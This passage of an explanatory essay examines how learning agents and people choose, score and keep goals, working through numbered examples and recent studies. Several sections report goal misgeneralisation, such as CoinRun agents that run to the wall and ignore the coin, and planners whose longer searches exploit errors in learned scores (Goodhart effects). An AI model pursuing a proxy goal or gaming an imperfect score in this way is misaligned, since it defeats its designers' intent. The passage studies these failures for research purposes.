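The remaining distance is zero if s′ counts as reaching the target, and infinite if the game ends at s′ without the agent reaching it.

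Distance estimates for a reachable target stay finite because the distance is zero once the agent arrives, but the agent never arrives at an unreachable one. Suppose the network first estimates that an unreachable target is 3 steps away from everywhere. The first correction raises one state's estimate to 4, a later correction raises its neighbour's to 5, and the estimates keep growing as training continues. At an infinite distance, the discount γᵏ is zero, so the imagined reward at the target adds nothing to a plan.

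The network learns a probability for each number of steps, not just an average. An agent can add up these probabilities to find its chance of arriving within any deadline the network covers. For example, if the probabilities of arriving in exactly one, two and three steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of arriving within three steps is 0.6.

The rule works only if the training data include unreachable targets, which they usually do not. Programs that learn to reach goals commonly take a state from an episode and treat it as if it had been the goal. This technique, hindsight relabelling, lets them learn from failed attempts. But every relabelled goal is a state that the agent reached, so the evaluator gets no examples of unreachable ones. The training data for Müller and colleagues' planning networks had a similar gap, because they contained no values for the actions that the planner passed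 over.

Zhao and colleagues filled the gap with two more sources of examples. The evaluator also trains on the targets that the generator proposes, including the impossible ones, and on states from earlier episodes of the same task. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in a later one. Pairing a shield-only state from the first episode with a sword-only state from the second gives the evaluator an example of a blocked target. In the standard mixture, half the examples came from the same episode and a quarter from each of the new sources.

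About 3% of the generator's proposals were impossible and about 5% were blocked. Even these small shares matter, because an agent compares many proposals and picks the one that looks best. If 8% of proposals are unreachable and the agent independently draws ten, the chance that at least one is unreachable is about 57%. The agent can then pick an unreachable state if its score is too high.

The researchers attached the evaluator to three existing planning programs. Two of them, Skipper and LEAP, choose intermediate states to head for. The researchers trained these two on 50 versions of each game, then tested them on new versions with more or less lava. Over 20 independent training runs, both programs chose unreachable targets less often with the evaluator and succeeded more often in the new versions.

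LEAP needed help more because it plans a single chain of intermediate states, and one unreachable state makes the whole chain unusable. If it drew three states at random from the same generator, about 22% of its chains would contain an unreachable state. LEAP failed so often on a 12-by-12 grid that Zhao and colleagues used an 8-by-8 grid for it instead.

The most useful examples usually matched the problem. In the sword-and-shield game, where blocked targets were the main difficulty, Skipper did best with examples from earlier episodes. In a second game, the agent started with both items, so no target was blocked, and Skipper did best with examples from the generator. LEAP, however, did best with examples from the generator even in the sword-and-shield game, probably because they also improved its estimates for reachable targets.

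The third program, Dyna, also trains its value function on imagined steps. If an imagined step leads to an impossible state, it learns from an event that could never happen. With the evaluator, Dyna ignored any imagined next state that had less than a 5% estimated chance of following in one step. Its value estimates became more accurate and it performed better in both games.

People rarely aim for one exact state. The goal "a bakery by the sea" covers thousands of imaginable shops, many of which could never exist. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a goal is reachable as long as at least one of the states it covers is reachable, even if others are impossible. They also tested targets covering up to five neighbouring states, and the evaluator's estimates again came close to the correct distances.

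All these results come from small grids, where the researchers could calculate the correct distances. They also adapted the evaluator to DreamerV2, a more general agent that learns a world model, but lacked the computing power to produce results with it. It is not yet known how well an evaluator would recognise an impossible plan in a world as complicated as the baker's.

An evaluator can also reject too many goals. Its estimates describe how the agent behaves now, so a goal may look out of reach only because the agent has not yet learned the necessary skills. Someone who has never made bread has little chance of running a bakery next month, but might manage it after two years of training. An agent that wrongly dismisses reachable goals may also turn to riskier ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes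 this work, describes hallucination and creativity as two sides of the same ability to generalise. A strict filter on hallucinated goals will therefore tend to restrict creative ones too.

The thesis also connects the evaluator with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in new situations where the two differ. Zhao argues that rejecting bad targets reduces this problem. But the evaluator measures only distance, so it can reject a wrong goal only if it is also unreachable. It would accept a harmful goal that the agent could easily achieve.

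### Bonuses for uncertainty

The target-value formula suits an agent that is trying to get the best result from its next attempt. An agent that is still practising may do better to choose a goal that it is unsure it can reach, because it will learn something whether it succeeds or fails.

*Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) turned this idea into a rule. The agent trains several value functions separately and favours goals for which their estimates differ. Suppose three of them estimate the chance of reaching each goal. Their estimates might be 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 for an easy goal; 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for a hopeless one; and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 for one at the edge of the agent's abilities. The standard deviation is about 0.01 for the first two goals and 0.29 for the third, so the agent practises the third. This resembles Goal GAN's preference for goals of intermediate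 difficulty, but the agent doesn't have to attempt each goal many times to measure its success rate.

*Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2023) also uses the disagreement between value functions and gives extra weight to goals in states that the agent has rarely visited. Neither rule depends on whether a goal is useful for anything else, and the same is true of Goal GAN.

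Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, added a sense of direction. Their agent has one difficult final target, g*, and receives no reward for partial progress towards it. At the start of each episode it picks an easier goal g from the states it has already reached. It chooses the g with the highest score on

α[V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α)[V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*)]

Here V(s, g) is minus the number of steps the agent expects to take from s to g, so a shorter journey has a higher value. The symbol σ is the standard deviation across several critics, and β sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The first bracket covers the journey from the starting state s₀ to g, the second covers the journey from g to the final target, and the weight α sets the balance between them.

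Suppose β = 1 and the agent has two candidates:

| Candidate | Steps from the start | Uncertainty | Steps to the final target | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 60 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 40 | 15 |

The bracketed terms are −9 and −55 for A, and −22 and −25 for B. With α = 0.5, A scores −32 and B scores −23.5, so the agent tries B. With α = 0.9, A scores −13.6 and B scores −22.3, so it settles for A. The agent raises α when it fails too often and lowers it when it succeeds too often, aiming to reach about half of the goals it chooses.

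A sense of direction matters most when there are many directions to explore. A maze ten cells wide has 100 cells in two dimensions but a million in six. Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested several methods on mazes with two to six dimensions. Methods without a sense of direction eventually solved the two-dimensional mazes but consistently failed in more than three dimensions. DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions. It also learned faster than the alternatives to move a simulated four-legged robot through a maze and to move a cube with a robot arm.

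The researchers also proved a limit on how many episodes the agent needs before it can reach the final target. The limit grows with the distance to the target but does not depend on the total number of possible goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true values are weighted sums of features the agent already knows. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works in practice.

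DISCOVER needs someone else to supply the final target, g*, and its value function measures only how close states are to one another. An agent that forms its own goals would have to choose g* another way, such as by scoring imagined states with the critic it learned from reward. It could then use a rule like DISCOVER's to plan its practice. With the seaside shop as g*, the baker would try the market stall before juggling bread rolls, because the stall is a step toward the shop.

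If an agent applied uncertainty bonuses to imagined states, an impossible state could receive a large bonus, because the critics have never been trained on it and their estimates of its value may differ widely. DISCOVER avoids this because it chooses only among states the agent has already reached. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave the generation of new goals to future work.

The bonuses also make more sense for practice than for a major commitment. If an attempt takes a few seconds in a simulator, too much optimism does little harm, because a failed attempt corrects the agent's estimates and the agent can try something else. A baker who spends three years and all their savings on a shop that fails also learns from it, but may never have another chance to use the lesson.

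### How people weigh value, reachability and delay

Migó and Treadway (2026) suggest in *What's the Goal?* that people weigh similar considerations. They discuss three that seem especially relevant to depression and anxiety: how valuable a goal is, how reachable it is and how far in the future it is. They base this proposal on earlier experiments and clinical practice, and did not run a new test of it.

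They divide reachability into effort efficacy, which is how much progress a person's effort produces given how demanding the effort is, and the likelihood of the outcome regardless of effort. The baker can improve the shop's chances by learning to make better bread, but can't control whether a storm closes the seafront for the summer. The distinction matters because a person can have good reason to want something but no reason to work for it. Migó and Treadway cite experiments in which people put in more mental effort when the reward was high and their effort strongly influenced the result.

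People also often give small probabilities too much weight and moderate ones too little, which can make a remote prospect look better than it is. They can therefore choose poorly even when they estimate a goal's value accurately.

The agents described so far use a constant discount factor, so each extra year of delay reduces value by the same proportion. People often discount the future hyperbolically instead, which means the first years of delay reduce value by the largest proportions. In one simple version, present value is the undelayed value divided by one plus the delay in years.

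Suppose the baker values the shop at 10 and a long holiday at 4, and can afford only one of them. The holiday is two years away and the shop five. The shop is now worth 10/6 = 1.7 and the holiday 4/3 = 1.3, so the baker plans for the shop. Two years later, the holiday is available immediately and worth 4, while the shop is three years away and worth 10/4 = 2.5. The baker now prefers the holiday, although neither the shop nor the holiday has changed. With a constant discount factor, the order would have stayed the same.

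Migó and Treadway argue that people, too, can get stuck on unreachable goals. Someone who worries a lot may want complete certainty about a past or future event. Thinking it over may help at first, but the person keeps thinking even after there is nothing more to find out, because the goal remains unmet. Others set a standard they are bound to miss, such as going from no exercise to two hours every morning.

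Repeated failure may then teach people that their effort makes no difference. They can be right about the original goal but may apply the same conclusion to other goals that they could reach. Migó and Treadway suggest that they may also stop imagining rewarding futures, which would leave them with few candidates to evaluate. On this account, people can have trouble because of the goals they choose, even if their ability to learn from reward is intact. Testing this idea would require experiments that let people set their own goals, which most laboratory tasks do not.

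### Choosing a goal and keeping it

The highest-scoring candidate becomes a goal only if the agent keeps it in mind and plans towards it. A value function can guide behaviour without that commitment, through habit or look-ahead. For example, a chess program can compare the possible positions afresh each turn, without storing any of them as its aim, and still play as though it had been planning an attack for some time.

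An agent with an explicit goal can make each step towards it, such as saving for the deposit on the shop, a smaller goal. It can also return to the goal after an interruption. Explicit goals can also come from sources other than a critic. For example, a language-model agent can receive a goal in words from its user, write a plan and work through the steps one at a time.

Keeping a goal saves the agent from repeating the whole comparison at every step and protects it from small errors in its estimates. For example, an agent might be halfway between two wells that it values almost equally. If its estimates fluctuate slightly and it always heads for whichever well currently scores higher, it may turn round several times before it drinks.

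In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the agent pursues a target until it arrives or reaches the deadline. It could also check on the way whether the target is still worth pursuing. Suppose the agent has completed three of the five steps to the far target in the earlier example. If the hardest part is over and its probability of success has risen to 0.5, the target now scores 0.9² × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 4.5. If the probability has fallen to 0.05, the score is only 1.2, and the agent should switch to a target worth 3 if one is still two steps away. The steps it has already taken affect the decision only by changing the remaining distance and the probability of success.

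### Why people stick with a goal

People do not always make this calculation well. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, studied persistence with a game in which players collected cat, hat and car tokens. A complete suit of seven matching tokens earned 10 points, and an incomplete suit earned nothing. In each round, the player chose a type and had some chance of getting a token of that type.

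The chances changed every 30 rounds. In one block, for example, choosing cats gave a player an 80% chance of a token, while choosing hats or cars gave a 20% chance. In the next block, a different type became the easiest to collect. Players could switch between types without penalty and kept the tokens they had already collected, even if they left a suit unfinished.

Sometimes it was right to finish a suit that had become harder to collect. A player who needs one more token and has a 20% chance of getting it each round will wait five rounds on average, while collecting a whole new suit at 80% takes almost nine. But a player who needs two tokens at 20% will wait ten rounds on average, and could collect five tokens at 80% in just over six.

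Aenugu and O'Doherty compared the players with a program that estimated the discounted reward from finishing each suit. When the program's choice differed from the suit with the most tokens, players more often chose the suit with the most tokens. They were also less likely to switch away from that suit and tended to return to it after trying something else. As a result, they completed fewer suits than the program. In one experiment they did only slightly better than a second program that always pursued the suit closest to completion, and in another they did no better.

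The players may not have realised how much the chances differed. In a further experiment, the researchers told them the chances at the start of each block, such as 80–20, but not which type was the easy one. Players did better but still favoured their most advanced suit too often.

To explain this, Aenugu and O’Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, by analogy with mass times velocity in physics:

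momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Progress is the fraction of the goal the person has completed, and the person learns the rate from experience. Suppose a player has five of the seven cats and two of the seven hats, and has learned rates of 0.8 for cats and 0.2 for hats. The momentum is 5/7 × 0.8 = 0.57 for cats and 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.06 for hats. Then a new block begins and the true rates swap. After a run of failures, the player lowers the rate for cats to 0.2, but cats still have a momentum of 0.14, more than the 0.06 for hats. The player can learn that hats now have a rate of 0.8, and so a momentum of 0.23, only by trying them again.

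The researchers' full momentum model learns the rate from temporal-difference errors. It matched the players' choices better than the alternatives, which included a forward-looking model that learned the chances slowly and a model that learned which type was easiest and stuck with it. All the models allowed for a simple tendency to repeat the last choice, so that tendency alone doesn't explain the momentum model's better fit. The momentum model fit better than the easiest-type model for 72% of players in the first experiment and 58% of those who knew what kind of block they were in. The other 42% of the informed players completed more suits than the 58%.

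The forward-looking model also reproduced the main patterns, so these experiments could not clearly distinguish it from momentum. Aenugu and O'Doherty therefore ran another version in which the suits needed four, six and eight tokens. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens for either suit, but has completed 50% of one and 75% of the other. Momentum again fitted the choices best. The forward-looking model wrongly predicted that players would prefer the shortest suit, while momentum did not predict that players would avoid the six-token suit in some blocks.

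Relying on momentum is sometimes reasonable, because it requires no simulation of the future and keeps a person from abandoning a good goal after a few unlucky rounds. When Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated games in which the chances drifted gradually, momentum did about as well as looking ahead. It did worse when the chances suddenly reversed, as they did in the game people played.

Momentum can better explain why someone keeps a goal than why they adopted it. A new goal has no progress, so its momentum is zero, and the model needs a separate term to give the goal an initial value. The predicted value of an imagined state could supply that value. Once the person has made some progress, momentum might sustain the goal even if the original prediction was poor.

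The experimenters set the players' goals, though, and everyone knew a suit was worth 10 points. Someone pursuing a state they have never experienced also has to find out whether it is worth having, and progress toward it may not help with that. After two years of saving, the baker has good evidence that they are closer to opening the shop, but still doesn't know what running it will be like.

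## Why high scores for unfamiliar states are often wrong

The would-be baker chose the seaside shop because it looked better than every other life they had imagined. The highest estimate in a comparison like this is usually too high, because the baker is more likely to choose an option they overestimate than one they underestimate. The problem is worst for unfamiliar options, whose estimates tend to have the largest errors.

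### Choosing the highest score selects for error

Suppose an agent imagines ten states that are all truly worth 0, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The scores average about 0, but the highest averages about 1.5. With 100 states the highest averages about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2. The more states the agent compares, the more it expects from the highest-scoring one, although all are worth the same. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

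*Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that work from images, gives an approximate formula. If N candidates have nearly equal true values and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the best candidate looks better than it is by about

σ√(2 log N)

This is too high for short lists (2.1 instead of 1.5 for ten candidates), but it shows that the overestimate grows in proportion to the errors and only slowly with the number of candidates. Halving the errors halves the overestimate, but cutting the list from 1,000 candidates to 100 reduces it by less than a quarter.

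Searching still helps if the candidates' true values differ. Suppose those values also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 on average, half of it true value and half error. The agent gets about 1.8 instead of the predicted 3.5, but a candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on average. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates increases both the average overestimate and the average true value of the chosen candidate.

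Considering more candidates can make an agent's choices worse when some value estimates have larger errors than others. Suppose an agent has ten familiar candidates, whose estimates have an error variance of 0.25, and 100 novel ones, whose estimates have an error variance of 4. The true values in both groups are spread around 0 with a variance of 1. If the agent considers only the familiar candidates, the highest-scoring one scores about 1.7 and is worth about 1.4. If it adds the novel ones, the highest-scoring candidate is nearly always novel, scores about 5.6 and is worth about 1.1.

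### Extrapolation error

Estimates for unfamiliar states have larger errors because no experience has corrected them. The gap between the estimated and true value of states unlike the training data is called extrapolation error. It is easiest to see in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything itself. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described the problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2019).

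Suppose the records of a maze include many left turns at a certain junction, worth 2 each, and no right turns. A right turn is truly worth 0, but the network happens to estimate it at 6. When the agent updates its estimate for the state before the junction, it uses the highest estimate among the actions at the junction. With γ = 0.9, the target is therefore 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 instead of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the target one state further back is about 4.9. A bad guess about an untried action has raised the estimates for states that the records cover well. An agent in the maze would turn right, find no reward and correct the estimate, but an agent with only the records keeps using the wrong estimate in its updates.

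Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this by training the value function to give lower estimates for actions that the agent might otherwise choose and higher estimates for actions in the data. If it lowers the estimate for a right turn from 6 to 1, the agent turns left and the earlier states get the correct values. The penalty that Müller and colleagues added to their planning networks works similarly. The drawback is that the agent would also turn left if the right turn were truly worth 10.

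Another method, implicit Q-learning, estimates the value of a state from recorded actions only, so it never has to estimate the value of untried ones. It gives more weight to the actions that turned out well. If half the recorded actions were worth 0 and half 10, an ordinary average would be 5, but if good results count nine times as much as bad ones, the estimate becomes 9. The agent thus learns how well it could do by choosing the best recorded actions. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to learn from records of several related tasks.

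Errors in a world model's predictions can also distort an agent's value estimates. Nakhaei and colleagues prove a limit on this distortion. If γ is 0.9 and no reward is larger than 1, an error of 0.01 in the predicted rewards can shift a value by at most 0.1. An error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities of the next state can shift it by as much as 0.9, because one wrong step affects everything after it.

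A person or machine considering a new goal is much like an offline learner, because neither can yet test its predictions by experience. The baker, for example, can't do so until the shop opens.

### When planners search for longer

Several studies from 2026 examined what happens when a planner searches harder using an imperfect score. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) trained planners on fixed records from simulated mazes and robot tasks. Their planner considers short sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses a learned value function to estimate how much closer it would bring the agent to a given goal.

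Across 30 datasets, the agent succeeded 28% of the time when it took the actions its policy suggested, but only 10% of the time when it searched freely for better ones. Hu and Xu attribute this drop to the search finding actions unlike any in the records, for which the predicted progress was unreliable. When they restricted the same kind of search to actions that a policy trained to imitate the records might produce, success rose to 40%, and a search method of their own raised it to 52%. Even with the restriction, success on some datasets rose and then fell as the search continued, while the predicted progress kept increasing.

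*CriticJEPA* (2026) measured the same divergence step by step. Its planner repeatedly adjusts a sequence of actions to reduce the predicted distance to a goal. Over the first ten adjustments, the distance that remained after the robot carried out the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between the two had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The predicted distance equals the true distance minus the amount by which the model underestimates it. The planner can therefore reduce the predicted distance by finding a better plan or by finding one whose distance the model underestimates more, and it cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the predicted distance.

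*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports similar results for scores learned from people's preferences. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Searching harder with a learned score lowered the true return on every robot task but one. With a perfectly accurate score, searching harder kept the return steady or raised it on all tasks but one. The score learned from 300 human judgements failed fastest.

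The study distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a drawer task, the estimated return rose sharply as the true return fell, which suggests that the planner had found states whose scores were too high. In a task where the robot slides a plate, the estimated return fell along with the true return. The planner kept choosing plans that looked good in advance but looked worse when it planned again from the new situation.

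The exception was a task in which the robot opens a window. Search helped there, even though most of the states were already unlike the training data before any search. The planner tries 256 random variations on a plan, and most of them make the plan worse. In the window task, the variations lowered true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and picking the highest-scoring one raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. In the other tasks, the variations lowered true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and the score was only accurate enough to recover part of the loss. Search can therefore help even in unfamiliar states, if picking by score raises the return more than the random variations lower it.

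Other planners did better with more search. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner that had to push a T-shaped block into place with a single plan succeeded 12.5% of the time after a small search and 67.4% after a wide one, using the same score both times. In *V-VLAPS* (2026), a robot planner that could search for ten minutes succeeded 87.4% of the time with or without learned value estimates. With 30 minutes, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with them and 88.4% without. This gain is modest for 500 trials of each planner, but it is the opposite of what happened in the failures.

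Part of the explanation may be that only some errors affect a choice. An agent that misjudges the colour of every wall in a maze can still rank the routes correctly. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) found that errors in irrelevant features left a simulated agent's imagined path on the true one, while errors in relevant features pulled it further away as they grew. Each imagined step that a deeper search adds is another chance for a relevant error to change the decision. Hu and Xu's results fit this explanation. On one dataset, a world model trained only to predict values led to 78.4% success, while a version trained to predict the next state led to 28.0%, even though the second predicted states far more accurately.

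None of these planners chose its own final goal, and most of the scores measured closeness to a target rather than worth. But the selection effect is the same whatever the score measures, and an agent that invents its own goals has even more freedom to find states that its value function overrates.

### When reward does not reveal which feature matters

The errors described so far vary more or less at random from one candidate to the next. A value function can also be consistently wrong because it has learned to value something that accompanied reward in training but did not cause it. This can lead to goal misgeneralisation when the agent meets a situation where the two no longer occur together.

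Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This result was consistent across ten training runs, each with a different random starting point.

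The reward was correct, since only the coin gave any. But during training the agents reached the coin and the far right at the same time, so, as in the two-feature example, they could not learn from experience which one mattered. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels separated the two, and the agents then went for the coin much more often.

Langosco and colleagues then tested the actor and the critic separately. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than at the beginning or in the middle, and the coin made no significant difference. They also made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall all 114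 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, but neither had learned to seek the coin.

These agents had no explicit goals, so "goal" here only describes what their behaviour seems to aim at. If such an agent also imagined states and scored them with its critic, it would adopt the goal of standing by the wall, whether or not the coin was there. Someone who had watched it play would have predicted a different goal, because the actor's habits do not show what the critic values.

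An agent can also keep valuing a means after it stops being useful. In another of the games, agents received a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless.

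### Which features an agent carries into new situations

When several features accompany reward, an agent's later choices depend on which of them it has learned to value. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents, each trained in a different way. The agents moved through small mazes and received a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then another.

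Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training, and ran 100 trials for each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had required them to choose between objects. When the researchers used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

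Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, though the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. Agents trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while those trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

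This ranking does not apply to all agents. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. The two studies used different objects, and each result comes from how a particular network processes images, not from what is worth pursuing.

Earlier goals also affected later ones. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds. When both goals were red, with an agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross, the agent valued red even more than before but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

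Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features, and training on an object raises the weights of its features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2, all weights start at 0, and every feature learns at the same speed:

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
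| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 1, because it is red. The shortfall is only 1, and the agent splits it between red and cross, so cross ends up at 0.5 instead of 1. The weight for diamond doesn't fall, because the second set of mazes has no diamonds. In the full model, the agent also learns the weights of different features at different speeds. With the parameters that Brown and Young fitted, and weights that start at zero, an agent trained on a red cross assigns about two-thirds of the value to cross and one-third to red.

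For a larger set of 298 agents, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer about 88% of the time. A version that used only the last goal was right 77% of the time, so earlier training matters. A version that used both goals but ignored their order reached 87%, which suggests that order matters in only a minority of cases. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and type of network, and Brown and Young trained each one only once. They also measured behaviour, which depends on the actor, and the CoinRun results show that the critic may have learned something different.

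If critics carry over old values in the same way, an agent will score imagined new states partly by features that stopped bringing reward long ago. The would-be baker may overrate the shop because its striped awning is like the one at the café where they had the first job they enjoyed, and years of other work may not have corrected this.

### Discounting scores by their uncertainty

Random errors have a well-known statistical remedy, which is to trust a score less if it is less certain. If true values are spread around 0 with a known variance, the best estimate of a candidate's true value is

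adjusted score = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + error variance)

Suppose the true values have a variance of 1. A familiar candidate with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 has an adjusted score of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6. A novel candidate with a score of 5 and an error variance of 4 has an adjusted score of 5 × 1/5 = 1.0. The familiar candidate is therefore the better choice, despite its lower original score.

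The same adjustment fixes the earlier problem with ten familiar candidates and 100 novel ones:

| Candidates | How the agent chooses | Average score it acts on | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 familiar | Original score | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 familiar, 100 novel | Original score | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 familiar, 100 novel | Adjusted score | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With adjusted scores, the agent no longer expects more than it gets. It also does slightly better than if it had ignored the novel candidates, because it picks one of them when the evidence is strong enough.

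In practice an agent does not know the error variance and has to estimate it, often from the disagreement between several value functions. DISCOVER adds this disagreement to a score as a bonus, while a cautious agent subtracts it. TD-MPC2, a planner that Hu and Xu used for comparison, averages five estimates, multiplies their standard deviation by half the size of the average, and subtracts the result from the average. If the average is 4, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a score of 4 − 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 3, and a standard deviation of 2 gives 0. Hu and Xu's own method has no such penalty, but they suggest adding one to stop long searches from exploiting errors.

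Comparing value functions is a poor way to detect errors they all share. In the original CoinRun experiment, every training level had the coin beside the wall. Five critics trained on those levels might all learn to value the wall and give similarly high scores to an imagined wall with no coin, so a penalty based on their disagreement would barely lower those scores. Adjusting for uncertainty works well against the optimiser's curse, but less well against goal misgeneralisation, which can produce estimates that are confident and wrong.

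### Whether caution blocks good ideas

Byrnes objects that a penalty on unfamiliar states would also stop an agent from having good new ideas, since an original solution is unlike anything in the agent's experience. A commenter replied that it need not. In the commenter's proposal, the agent estimates how uncertain it is about each idea and subtracts a penalty from the idea's score based on that uncertainty, with five standard deviations as a rule of thumb. If an idea looks promising but very uncertain, the agent looks for a safe way to learn more, such as a small experiment. This reduces the uncertainty and therefore the penalty, and the agent can adopt the idea if it still looks good.

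The disagreement depends partly on the size of the penalty. Suppose the novel candidate with an adjusted score of 1.0 now competes with a familiar one whose original score of 1 is adjusted to 0.8. A cautious agent subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty that remains after the adjustment. In the last row of the table, the agent first runs a trial that is as accurate as its estimates for familiar candidates and gives a result of 1.0.

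| Candidate | Adjusted score | Remaining standard deviation | Minus one standard deviation | Minus five standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| Novel | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.1 | −3.5 |
| Novel, after a trial | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.6 | −1.2 |

An agent that uses only the adjusted scores chooses the novel candidate. If it subtracts even one standard deviation, it rejects the novel candidate in favour of one that is worse on average, which is the loss Byrnes has in mind. After the trial, the agent chooses the novel candidate with either penalty, as the commenter would expect.

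Byrnes is right only if good and bad new ideas look about equally uncertain to the agent and it has no easy way to tell them apart. A penalty large enough to stop the bad ideas will then stop the good ones too. This is most plausible for goals that are hard to try on a small scale. By renting a seafront kiosk for a week in August, the baker could learn a lot about the queues but very little about trade during a wet February in the third year.

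The commenter is right only if safe, informative trials are available and the agent estimates its own uncertainty accurately. The commenter considers the statistical problem solved, which is true if the error variance is known, as in the tables here. But the agent has to estimate this variance for states where it has no data, and if all its estimates share a mistake, it may not realise that it needs a trial. The agent also has to consider the right explanations. The CoinRun agent has no reason to test a wall without a coin if "coins matter" is not among its hypotheses.

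Broad experience may make the penalty less important. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) let simulated agents explore four environments out of curiosity, each for the equivalent of about two hours. The agents sought out situations that a cautious agent would avoid, where several learned models made different predictions about what would happen next. Bagatella and Martius then trained value functions on the records. Methods designed for fixed data, including one that penalises uncertainty, did not consistently outperform a standard method without such corrections. They suggest that this is at least partly because the records were so exploratory. The agents had already visited many of the states that a penalty would have made them avoid, but in simulators, where a bad experience does no lasting harm.

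## What could make the value of a new kind of outcome correct

An estimate can be too high only if there is a correct value for it to exceed. The untried right turn in the maze has a correct value, because anyone could send the agent that way and see that it receives nothing. The correct value of the shop the would-be baker wants is harder to determine, because it depends on what the baker will find rewarding after years of wanting a shop and then years of running one. If wanting or running the shop changes what the baker finds rewarding, there is no fixed value against which to judge today's estimate.

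An estimate has grounding if something outside it, such as later reward or another person's judgement, can show it to be wrong. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have found reasons to doubt that estimates for really new outcomes have much grounding.

### If goals come before values

Runners' satisfaction with a marathon depends on the time they set out to beat, according to research that Molinaro and Collins cite in their review. A runner who finishes in 3 hours 50 minutes may be delighted if the goal was four hours but miserable if it was three and a half. Here the runner sets the goal before the race, and that goal determines the value of the result.

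In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Nadav Amir, Stas Tiomkin and Angela Langdon argue that this makes value useless for choosing goals. If an agent's goal determines its value function, the agent needs a goal before it has any values to choose with, which they call a "vicious circularity". One repair is to add a higher criterion, such as weighing a goal's usefulness against the mental effort it takes. Amir and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the agent has that measure of usefulness, or why it counts mental effort but not physical, emotional or social burdens. A preference about preferences would need another preference to justify it, and so on without end.

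A defender of value-based choice can answer each step:

| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| An agent's goal determines what it values | This is true of V_g, the value function for a goal the agent already has, but not of V, which it learned from its original reward |
| The agent therefore has no values with which to choose a goal | It can use V, which it has before it chooses |
| Any higher preference needs a further one to justify it | The chain can end in a reward that evolution or a designer fixed |

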